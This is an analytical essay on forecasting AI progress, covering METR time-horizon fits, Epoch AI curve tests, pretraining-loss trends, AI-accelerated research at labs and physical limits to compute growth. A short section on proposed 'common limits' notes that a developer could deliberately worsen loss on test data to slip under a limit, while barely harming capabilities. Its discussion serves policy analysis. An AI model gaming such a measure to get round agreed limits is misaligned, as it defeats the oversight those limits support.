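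METR fits the logarithms of the horizons, while Ge and colleagues fitted the raw times. Least squares on raw times gives the older models almost no weight. On METR's original tasks, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 8.5 minutes and GPT-5 had a horizon of 137 minutes. A curve that gave GPT-4 a horizon of zero would add 8.5², or 72, to the total squared error, while a curve that missed GPT-5 by only 10% would add 13.7², or 188. On a logarithmic scale, a predicted horizon of zero would be an infinitely large error.

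The fit therefore depends mostly on the models released after September 2024. On a linear scale, their time horizons rose in roughly a straight line. A rising logistic curve is both steep and nearly straight only around its inflection point, so fitting one to these few models almost guarantees an inflection point somewhere among them.

Fitting the logarithms of the horizons suits the data better than fitting the raw times, because the errors grow with the horizons. METR's confidence intervals for GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 both span a factor of about four. In raw time, GPT-4's interval is 5 minutes wide and Opus 4.5's more than 9 hours, so a raw fit gives the most weight to the least certain numbers. Epoch AI also takes logarithms of the horizons in its analysis of whether progress has accelerated.

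The date of the inflection point implies a ceiling, which can be checked against later models. OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, two months after the inflection point, so the curve was already above half its ceiling. If the curve passes close to GPT-5's 137 minutes, the ceiling must be below about 274 minutes, or 4.6 hours.

Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 models, already had a time horizon above this ceiling. Aigazine reported METR's estimate as 4 hours 49 minutes, with a confidence interval from just under 2 hours to over 20. On METR's newer suite, GPT-5's time horizon is 214 minutes, which raises the implied ceiling to about 7 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 passed that in February 2026 with an estimate of about 12 hours, though its confidence interval starts below 7. By November, the best models could finish 40-hour tasks.

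A logistic curve can never double again after its inflection point, because it is already above half its ceiling. The measured horizon more than tripled in the six months from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6. Some of that increase may be noise. *METR Time Horizons*, an online post, notes that the 50% and 80% horizons used to rise together and have now diverged, which could mean that the latest 50% estimates are too high. But it is hard to believe that they are so far off that a measured 40 hours is really less than 7. The plateau implied by this curve did not happen, at least on tasks that a program can score.

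Ge and colleagues wanted to show how fragile such forecasts are. They said they weren't trying to make a rigorous forecast themselves, and they accepted continued exponential growth as plausible. The version they presented at a machine learning conference later that year had a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

### Exponential growth built from S-curves

Their second argument is better, and the failure of the first curve doesn't refute it. Several S-curves, each leveling off on its own, can multiply into something that looks exponential. Ge and colleagues treat a model's horizon as the product of two parts:

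horizon = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

The base part covers pretraining and other training that doesn't target reasoning, and the reasoning part applies only to reasoning models. Each part follows its own logistic curve, and the constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. In the fitted model, the base part passed its inflection point in November 2024, and the reasoning part was projected to pass its own in June 2026. The combined forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026 and then levels off.

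A product of S-curves can look much like an exponential. In a hypothetical example, five techniques each multiply performance by a factor that rises from 1 to 10 along a logistic curve with r = 3 per year, and the curves have their inflection points in years 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. Performance grows about tenfold every two years until year 8, then sevenfold in the next two years and only 4% in the two after that. On a log plot that ends in year 8, the points lie close to a straight line, and a reader can't tell from them whether anyone will discover a sixth technique.

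Modis describes similar chains of S-curves in products and technologies, and calculates that the transition is smoothest when the new curve is at 3% of its ceiling and the old one is at about 90%. Moore similarly broke chip progress down into three factors, which multiplied together until one of them ran out.

Ge and colleagues' mathematical proof supports their case less well. In it, all the parts grow exponentially from the start and then level off one after another. With five parts, the overall growth rate drops in steps from 5 units to 4, 3, 2, 1 and finally 0. On a log plot, the line would keep bending toward the horizontal. METR's data don't bend this way, since horizons have doubled faster since 2023 than over the whole period since 2019. Growth stays steady only if new parts keep arriving, as in the made-up example.

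Ge and colleagues conclude that METR's forecast amounts to predicting that breakthroughs will continue. They accept that this is a sensible extrapolation, because breakthroughs have been common over the past decade, but nothing guarantees the next one. They are right, and the same is true of most long exponential trends in technology. Relying on future breakthroughs also makes the forecast harder to test, because anyone can explain continued growth afterward by pointing to a new technique.

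Later evidence bears on their claim that base capabilities were leveling off. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimated that OpenAI's model can do tasks of roughly 15 to 40 minutes without writing out any reasoning, with a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour because the model passes nearly all the test tasks. The same team's median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, had been that such horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028. This ability is not quite the base part in the formula, since training a model to reason may also improve its immediate answers. Still, progress without written reasoning has been faster than expected, while growth in a base part past its inflection point should have been slowing.

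METR objects to logistic fits in general. It has seen no sign that growth in time horizons is slowing, and it warns that when the data cover only the left side of the curve, small changes in the data can produce "wildly different asymptotes" (ceilings). The Spanish data and Modis's simulations support this warning. But for the same reason, the data can't show that the ceiling is far away. Ge and colleagues also write that data alone can't rule out either continued exponential growth or a plateau.

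### When it is reasonable to call a plateau

Forecasters have good reason to expect a plateau when they know of a limit independently of the curve. The share of preprints can't exceed 100%, and Brazil's mosquito season ends however many cases there are. Most quantities in AI have no such simple limit, so forecasters have to estimate a ceiling from constraints on money, electricity or other resources.

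A measured fall in the growth rate can also distinguish an S-curve from steady exponential growth. Suppose a quantity takes the values 91, 167, 286, 444 and 615, which lie on a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1,000. The growth factor from one value to the next falls from 1.83 to 1.71, 1.56 and 1.38. If each value could be 10% too high or too low, a growth factor could be off by about 20%. The first drop, of 6%, could then easily be measurement error, while the total drop of 25% would be hard to explain that way. But by that point the quantity is past half its ceiling.

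Growth can slow and then settle at a lower rate, as it did for training compute after 2018, so a slowdown alone doesn't show that a plateau is coming. Evidence for a ceiling has to include a growth rate that keeps falling toward zero as the quantity rises. For a logistic curve, plotting the growth rate against the quantity gives a straight line that reaches zero at the ceiling, K.

Capabilities can also appear to plateau because scores are near the benchmark's maximum, so an analyst should first check that the best models still fail a good share of the tasks.

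If the growth rate hasn't fallen, the logistic formula gives a minimum distance to the ceiling. For example, if an analyst can rule out a fall of more than a fifth, a quantity on a logistic curve is at no more than a fifth of its ceiling, and the inflection point is at least two doubling times away. At the 131-day doubling time METR measured for models since 2023, that is almost nine months. Growth built from several S-curves can stop more suddenly, so even this short period isn't guaranteed.

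## Testing whether growth has sped up

A speed-up is as hard to recognize early on as a plateau. A curve with more adjustable parameters will fit past data at least as well as a straight line, so a closer fit is weak evidence that growth has sped up. A fairer test is to fit each curve to only the early data and then check how well it predicts the rest.

### Predicting data left out of the fit

Suppose a true score rises by 10 points a year from 100, but measurement errors make the values for years 0 to 3 come out as 100, 111, 119 and 132. The best-fitting straight line has a total squared error of 4.2. A quadratic curve, which adds a term in t², cuts the error to 3.2, but the extra term only captures noise. In year 6 the true score is 160, while the line predicts 162 and the quadratic predicts 172.

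In April 2026, Epoch AI ran this kind of test on four measures of AI capability. Two were the Epoch Capabilities Index and the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon. The third was an index that Epoch AI built from several math benchmarks, and the fourth was a similar index for WeirdML V2, in which models write code to solve unusual machine-learning problems. It compared eight curves, where y is the score and t is time:

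| Curve | Formula | What it assumes about progress |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | Constant pace |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning models and all others | Reasoning models have their own starting level and pace |
| Line with at most one bend | Two joined lines, or one | One trend break, if the data justify it |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c · ln t) | Acceleration that gradually fades |
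| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Pace rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Pace rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | a + b · e^(ct) | Pace multiplies by the same factor each year |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Score reaches infinity at date t₀ |

METR's measure is already logarithmic, so the exponential curve in the table would mean that the horizon's growth rate was itself growing exponentially.

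Epoch AI first fitted each curve to a starting set of at least four or five data points, which for its own index covered models released up to June 2024. It predicted the later scores, added one more observation, fitted the curves again, and repeated this until the data ran out. Its main measure of each curve was the typical error over the six months after the last data point in the fit, a period it had chosen in advance.

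It also prepared the data in four ways, because the choice of models alone can make growth appear to speed up. One version used only models that set records, and another used only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A third used the best score available on each day. The fourth drew straight lines between records, so that a burst of frequent releases would not look like faster progress. The broad conclusions were the same in all four.

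Three of the measures showed strong evidence of a speed-up over a single straight line fitted to the data since 2023. The reasoning split predicted best overall on these three. Reasoning models had jumped to a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. On WeirdML V2, the single straight line predicted best.

### What the comparison can and cannot separate

The test is good evidence against a constant pace since 2023 on three of the measures, but several accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the reasoning split. The reasoning split implies one switch to a faster, steady pace, while the hyperbola implies a pace that keeps rising until the formula breaks down. These forecasts barely differ over six months, though they diverge widely over longer periods.

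Suppose an index now rises by 14 points a year. In one forecast it keeps that pace, and in another its annual pace increases by 4 points each year. The forecasts differ by half a point after six months and by 18 points after three years. Testing six-month forecasts would hardly help distinguish the two, and testing three-year forecasts would require much more data than anyone has.

Fitting a separate line for reasoning models also relies on hindsight. No reasoning models existed in June 2024, so a forecaster could not have done this then. Separating them helps explain the past, but it doesn't help predict when the next new kind of model will arrive.

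The comparison also cannot identify the cause. Around the same time, developers gave models more compute for each answer, trained them to write out their reasoning, and used much more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Epoch AI labels this whole group of changes "reasoning".

The exception, WeirdML V2, may help to narrow this down. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers haven't focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. The other three measures consist mostly of programming and math, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. This suggests that the speed-up is partly limited to checkable tasks. However, WeirdML V2 has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a speed-up. The other three measures also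 cover similar skills, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

More data can show whether an apparent speedup is real. In 2025, METR's original report on time horizons noted that growth might have sped up in 2024, with time horizons doubling every three to five months. That estimate was based on six models. *METR Time Horizons* reports that data from later models confirmed the faster trend.

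### A plateau that ended

Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, shows a much sharper bend. It measures how badly a model predicts held-out text before its later training. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that the loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token in the text. A loss of 0.90 means a typical probability of e^(−0.90), or 41%, and a loss of 0.70 means 50%.

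In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's internal loss figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). All the models were tested on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two joined straight lines to these figures, leaving out an unreleased internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after a break in February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. The exact ratio depends on the method, and METR gives a range of four to ten times, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

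Before the break, the data looked like a plateau. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" once the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. Falling from 0.90, roughly the loss of GPT-4o, to 0.70 would take nine years on the old trend and 15 months on the new one. Extending the flat line at the end of 2025 would have been as bad a mistake as extending a boom just before it ends.

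The plateau reflected what OpenAI had been training, not a limit to pretraining. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, Epoch AI argued that competition had left OpenAI little time, so it focused on further training a smaller model. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) explains the break with a similar history. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements. Then, around March 2026, it finished a model code-named Spud, which OpenAI's Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming together. After that, the company could quickly use computing power it had already built up.

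According to gw, the steep part of the curve is mostly catching up, and ordinary human research is enough to explain it. The main rival explanation is that AI now speeds up the research. The timing fits gw's account well. That account predicts that the loss will fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up its backlog, whereas the fast decline should continue if AI is doing more and more of the work. There are only thirteen models, few of them from after the break, which is not enough data to tell which explanation is right. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute, which would at least show how much of the fall came from larger training runs.

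### Whether the bend is a measurement artifact

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve comes from how the company measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits its held-out sample is small.

One possible cause is the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. OpenAI switched to a new one between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected its figures for the change. Suppose a file has 1,000 tokens and a model's average loss is 0.90 per token, for a total of 900. If a new tokenizer splits the same file into 900 tokens, an equally good model still has a total loss of 900, but its average rises to 1.00. A model with a 10% lower total loss would have an average of 0.90, so the chart would show no progress.

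A change of tokenizer could have hidden real gains in 2024 and made the plateau look flatter than it was. It can't easily explain the break in 2026, because it would shift the curve once and leave the later slope almost unchanged. If it did hide gains, the loss fell faster before 2026 than the chart shows, and the ratio of 7.1 is too high.

The developer's choice of test data could matter too. A company's own code is a narrow sample, and a model trained on more similar code would predict the company's code better without improving as much on other text.

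Anthropic's pretraining losses, which Kaplan published on December 4, 2026, give some further evidence from a second developer. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. The change is less clear partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the earlier years, while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The companies used different test data, so their loss levels aren't directly comparable. Anthropic's milder bend fits gw's explanation, since a company that never stopped improving its pretraining would have less to catch up on.

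Capability indexes show no matching break in early 2026. This is puzzling because a model that predicts text better should usually be more capable. In a December 5 research note, which Techkoll summarizes, METR staff suggest that models also differ in how well they use a long answer. A model that reasons effectively over thousands of tokens can do well on benchmarks even if its pretraining loss has barely changed. OpenAI's models have relied on text prediction and long reasoning in different proportions over time, so the trend in loss can change when the trend in the indexes doesn't. This is a possible explanation, and METR reviewed the note less thoroughly than its regular reports.

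### The dispute over loss as a limit

Pachocki published the figures to support a proposal that developers agree on "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Developers would not go past a limit until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior, such as a successor to the monitors that now read a model's written reasoning.

Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he objects that it doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that comes afterward. The Chinese blog 极客慢生活 (2026) lists the figures behind this argument in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*. The capability scores come from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

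| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Capability rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3 with almost no change in loss. A limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet likewise had almost the same loss while their scores rose from 130 to 140.

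In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes two side effects that Anthropic expects from a limit on pretraining. Developers would have a reason to do more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. They could also use the wait to find better training methods and then advance quickly once the limit was lifted.

A shared limit would also need a shared unit. Davidmanheim (2026) observes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's tokenizer produces more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which gives Anthropic's models a lower loss per token. A naive comparison would therefore put Anthropic closer to any fixed limit. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove most of this difference, and OpenAI staff replied that such adjustments are not hard. A commenter on the post raised a more difficult problem, that a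 developer could deliberately worsen the loss on the test data while barely harming the abilities that matter. Davidmanheim thinks loss is still harder to manipulate than most measures, but agrees that limiting pretraining alone is not enough.

Kaplan's table is a strong argument against using loss by itself, but a weaker one against Pachocki's proposal, which also includes unspecified "other measurements." The table and the events of 2026 both suggest that a forecaster who follows only loss or only the capability indexes can miss a large change. Loss did not reflect the gains from reasoning, and the capability indexes did not reflect the recovery in pretraining.

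### Research acceleration at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Measurements inside the laboratories give more direct evidence of whether AI is speeding up its own development. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the public evidence behind METR's November 2026 estimate that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. They found that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

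That interval does not account for choices in the analysis, which moved the estimate between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR says the difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR would not be surprised if the true ratio were close to 1.3 or 3.

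The choice of models also affects whether the data show a faster slope or a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that the public models alone are compatible with a jump at Claude Mythos and an unchanged pace otherwise. Unreleased models make that hard to defend. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with several selections of models and found that a jump at Mythos combined with a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits quite well. If part of the change was a one-time jump, less of it can continue into the future.

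Even a real speedup may have an ordinary cause. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts, compares developers on the public Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's pace did not change until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. If AI assistance caused Anthropic's speedup, it is odd that the leading edge of the industry did not speed up twice. Anthropic may simply have gained from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did.

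METR accepts that causes other than AI probably helped start the speed-up. It guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of the speed-up, but calls this guess substantially uncertain. Outsiders can't check whether the evidence Anthropic redacted answers nostalgebraist's objection. The public data are much better evidence of a speed-up at Anthropic than of any particular cause.

If AI is the cause, its effect on researchers must be larger than the effect on progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the steps. Suppose better algorithms normally supply 53% of progress and training compute the rest, as growth rates of 6× and 5× per year imply. If compute keeps growing as before, doubling overall progress means that algorithms have to improve x times as fast, where

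0.47 + 0.53x = 2

This gives x = 2.9. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, so Cotra uses a simple model in which the pace of algorithmic progress is proportional to √(labor × experiment compute). If compute stays the same, labor has to rise by a factor of 2.9², or about 8. Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12.

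The agreement is encouraging, but the calculation magnifies any error in its starting point. With METR's ratio of 1.4 for all developers, x is about 1.8 and the required increase in labor is only about threefold. The calculation also assumes that AI caused the whole speed-up.

The measured ratio matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to research. Cotra thinks the evidence shows that the company has crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, but agrees that the catastrophic risks from those models were low.

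*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reported that Google DeepMind, by contrast, had found no significant speed-up in its own work, although AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organizational investment.

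The two findings are compatible because they concern different companies and different indexes, and Anthropic may use AI in its research more effectively than Google does. Google's explanation of the Argon score also shows that a higher slope doesn't prove AI is speeding up research, since more compute can also raise the slope. But Google's position has since shifted. In late November, The News International reported that Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu had called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

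### The population forecast for November 13, 2026

If better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, growth could become faster than exponential. Something similar seemed to be happening to the human population in 1960, when Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* in the journal *Science*. They fitted population estimates from almost two thousand years with the formula

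N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. This is hyperbolic growth, and it reaches infinity at 2026.87, the date in the title.

The table compares the formula with United Nations estimates of the actual population.

| Year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion |
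| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.9 billion |

Thirty years after the forecast, the population was still larger than predicted, so anyone who checked only the totals could have concluded that it was ahead of schedule. On the predicted date, it was about 8.3 billion.

The growth rate fell below the formula's prediction in the mid-1970s, about twenty years before the total population did, so it gave a much earlier warning. In the formula, the population grows at a yearly rate of 0.99/(2026.87 − t), which is 1.5% in 1960, 3.7% in 2000 and 14% in 2020. The actual rate peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s and then fell to about 1% by 2020.

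The forecast had a plausible mechanism. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people cooperate, so a larger population is better at overcoming the obstacles to its own growth. Michael Kremer made a related argument in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), that more people produce more inventions, which allow the world to support more people. He found that for most of history, larger populations had grown faster.

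The loop failed because richer and better educated parents chose to have fewer children, even though technology kept improving and the world could support more people. Women had about five children on average in the early 1960s and now have a little over two. The formula had no variable for family size, and a long record of past growth showed no sign that family size would fall.

The last part of the curve was biologically impossible in any case. With two years to go, the population would have had to double in one year, which would require every woman and girl on Earth to give birth about twice that year.

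### Superexponential growth in AI 2027

The best-known faster-than-exponential forecast for AI comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the forecasting group AI Futures Project in April 2025. Its forecasters extended METR's time horizon trend to estimate when AI would outperform the best human programmers. They gave substantial weight to both ordinary exponential growth and "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before.

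If the first doubling takes T months, the total for all later doublings is

T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = T / (1 − 0.9) = 10T

Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into a limited time. If the first takes 4.5 months, the horizon reaches infinity after 45 months.

The forecasters had two main arguments for this shape. An AI that can do a one-year project may need few new skills to do a two-year project, so later doublings could be easier. And an AI that can do everything people can do, at any length, would have an infinite horizon, which an exponential curve never reaches.

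In June 2025, a blogger called titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. Titotal objects that these arguments make some kind of acceleration plausible but don't support this particular curve or the 10% figure. Titotal also found that a widely shared graph of the forecast did not show the curve the model used.

Another objection is that the date predicted by the superexponential version hardly depends on how capable AI is today. With a target of 2,000 hours, about a year of work, and a first doubling of 4.5 months, the formula reaches the target in 31 months from a one-hour horizon and 41 months from a one-second horizon. A 3,600-fold difference in the starting horizon therefore changes the date by only ten months. If every doubling took 4.5 months, the same starting points would give 49 and 103 months.

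Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, replied that month. He accepted several of the criticisms and corrected the model, but still considered superexponential growth plausible. At the end of 2025, the group released a replacement, the AI Futures Model. Its forecast for the full automation of coding was several years later than the old model's, largely because the group expected less help from AI before then. The new model still allowed for the possibility that successive doublings get easier.

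METR's later measurements allow a rough comparison of the two growth curves. From GPT-4's 3.5 minutes in March 2023 to 40 hours in November 2026, the horizon doubled about 9.4 times in 44 months. If every doubling took the same time, each would have taken 4.7 months. If each took 10% less time than the one before, the first would have taken 7 months, and the next one after November 2026 would take 2.6. Both curves match the endpoints exactly, so only the results for AI models released between those dates can distinguish them.

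| Model | Measured horizon | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3.6 hours | 4.3 hours | 2.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours | 10.5 hours | 5.6 hours |

The constant doubling time fits both models' results better. But METR's confidence intervals start at 2.0 hours for GPT-5 and 5.3 hours for Opus 4.6, so they don't clearly exclude the superexponential curve. The 40-hour figure also comes from a newer set of tasks. If both curves are extended from November 2026, the superexponential curve reaches infinity in about 26 months, while constant doublings reach about 1,900 hours in the same period.

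The case for future acceleration therefore rests more on the mechanism than on the shape of past data. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three links. Better models must supply more research labor, that labor must increase total research effort, and that effort must produce better models. Davidson takes METR's findings at Anthropic as strong evidence for the first link. They are weaker evidence for the second, because a shortage of compute for experiments could still slow research later.

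## Working out what could stop the growth, and when

If a shortage of compute can slow research, forecasters need to know how soon one might come. They can estimate this before any slowdown appears in the data by identifying what drives the growth and which resource it uses up, then calculating how long that resource will last at the current pace.

### The time left before a limit

A quantity that now stands at x and multiplies by g each year reaches a limit L when x · g^t = L. Solving for t gives the number of years left:

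t = ln(L / x) / ln g

Anthropic's spending on compute is a good example. The driver is money from customers and investors, and the resource is the share of the economy that they can put into one company's computers. Epoch AI puts the spending at close to $40 billion a year, based on the third quarter of 2026, and its growth at 4× per year. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), which uses forecasts from the International Monetary Fund, gives a US GDP of $32.64 trillion for 2026. One percent of that is $326 billion, so the time left is

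ln(326 / 40) / ln 4 = 2.10 / 1.39 = 1.5 years

Counting from the middle of the third quarter, Anthropic's spending would reach 1% of US GDP in early 2028 and 10% in October 2029, 1.7 years later. Raising the limit tenfold always adds ln 10 / ln g years, where g is the annual growth factor, no matter how far away the original limit was.

| Growth factor | Years to 1% of US GDP | Years to 10% | Years gained from a tenfold higher limit |
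|---|---|---|---|
| 4× per year | 1.5 | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| 3× per year | 1.9 | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| 2× per year | 3.0 | 6.4 | 3.3 |
| 1.5× per year | 5.2 | 10.9 | 5.7 |

The date depends much more on the growth rate than on the limit. If growth slows from 4× to 2× per year, the wait for the 10% mark doubles from 3.2 to 6.4 years. Doubling the limit instead would add six months, and the limit would have to be about 80 times higher to add the full 3.2 years. A first estimate can therefore use a rough guess at the limit, as long as the growth rate is well measured.

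Sometimes the limit grows too. If it multiplies by g_L each year, the gap closes at the ratio of the two growth factors, and the formula becomes

t = ln(L / x) / ln(g / g_L)

US GDP in current dollars grew at an annual rate of 6.2% in the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Including that growth delays the 1% mark by less than a month and the 10% mark by less than two months.

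Reaching 1% of GDP wouldn't by itself stop spending from growing. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the whole AI industry's capital expenditure is already nearly $1 trillion a year, or about 3% of US GDP. But a single company spending 10% of GDP on computers would need more revenue than any company has ever had. If AI doesn't transform the economy by 2029, Anthropic's spending will have to fall below its current trend before then.

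### Spending that doubles every month

The same calculation shows that some trends can't last even a year. One is OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents, which was doubling every month. The software developer and blogger Willison (2026) posted OpenAI's chart for the median researcher, which shows about $600 a day in late August. Doubling every month for a year would multiply that by about 4,000, to about $2.5 million a day for each researcher.

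One possible limit is OpenAI's compute budget. Greg Brockman testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, or about $137 million a day. If OpenAI had 1,000 researchers (a made-up number), that would be $137,000 a day for each. Growing from $600 to $137,000 takes log₂(137,000 / 600), or 7.8, doublings. At one doubling a month, the researchers' coding agents would use the whole budget by the spring of 2027. A budget ten times as large would delay that by about three months. These figures use the prices outside customers pay, which probably overstates OpenAI's own cost, but halving the cost would add only a month.

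Monthly doubling may also not fit the data well. Spending rose from about $50 in April to $150 in June, stayed nearly flat into July and then jumped to $600. Willison's best guess is that the jump came when employees got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, spending rises when a better model arrives, and there's no reason to expect it to double again next month.

### Whether lenders will pay

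Growth in compute spending could end earlier if investors stopped lending. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines Anthropic's plan, announced in November 2025, to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Anthropic then had less than $9 billion in annualized revenue, but lenders have since committed nearly $50 billion.

About $34.5 billion of this pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips. A company created for the deal borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, has promised to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Most of that debt pays 5.75% interest. The remaining $4.5 billion has no such protection, and some investors accepted that risk in return for 8.5% interest. Another $15.2 billion is for building data centers, with similar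 support from Google.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. The deals support that for the next year or two but are weaker evidence for 2028, when Broadcom and its partners want the same structure to have financed more than 20 gigawatts. At about $34.5 billion per gigawatt, the chips alone would take almost $700 billion. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) puts the hyperscalers' entire expected capital expenditure for 2026 at about the same amount. The promises from Broadcom and Google also lose value as the sums grow, because the same downturn in AI would hurt both companies.

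### The 2024 audit

In August 2024, Epoch AI published the first full audit of physical limits, *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* It estimated the largest training run that each of several resources would allow by 2030, and concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 used, would probably be feasible by then. Electric power was the tightest limit, followed by chips, data, and the time signals need to travel through a large model and between chips.

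The table applies the time-to-limit formula to the audit's central estimates, assuming growth of 5× per year from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ operations in July 2025.

| Resource | Largest run possible in 2030 | Multiple of Grok 4 | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 2 × 10²⁹ operations | 400 | Early 2029 |
| Chips | 9 × 10²⁹ | 1,800 | Early 2030 |
| Data | 2 × 10³⁰ | 4,000 | Late 2030 |

The chip limit is 4.5 times as high as the power limit, but training compute would reach it only about a year later. The audit's ranges were wide, and a tenfold error in any limit moves the date when compute reaches it by 1.4 years. These are also limits for 2030, so a developer that needed that much power in early 2029 would probably find less available.

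### Electric power

According to the audit, a single data center campus could draw 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, and a training run spread over many sites could draw 2 to 45. OpenAI tripled its capacity in 2024 and again in 2025, reaching 1.9 gigawatts, and its internal forecast for 2027 is in the low double digits of gigawatts. If that means 12 gigawatts at the end of 2027, capacity would grow 2.5× per year in 2026 and 2027.

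At that rate, OpenAI would pass 45 gigawatts in mid-2029. By early 2032 it would need about 500 gigawatts, roughly the average output of all US power stations today. These totals cover all of OpenAI's computing, including serving customers, so a single training run would reach the audit's range later.

Power limits compute less than these figures suggest, because newer chips do more work per watt. Developers can also look for sites that already have a grid connection. Anthropic's buildout is split across five data center sites, each with 168 to 430 megawatts for computing. Several developers are building them in parallel, which is faster than waiting for one company to connect a single 1.4-gigawatt site.

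### Chips

The audit predicted that two steps in chip production would limit supply: advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into a single unit, and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor. Epoch AI found that these were the bottlenecks in 2025, while factories could make enough of the processors themselves.

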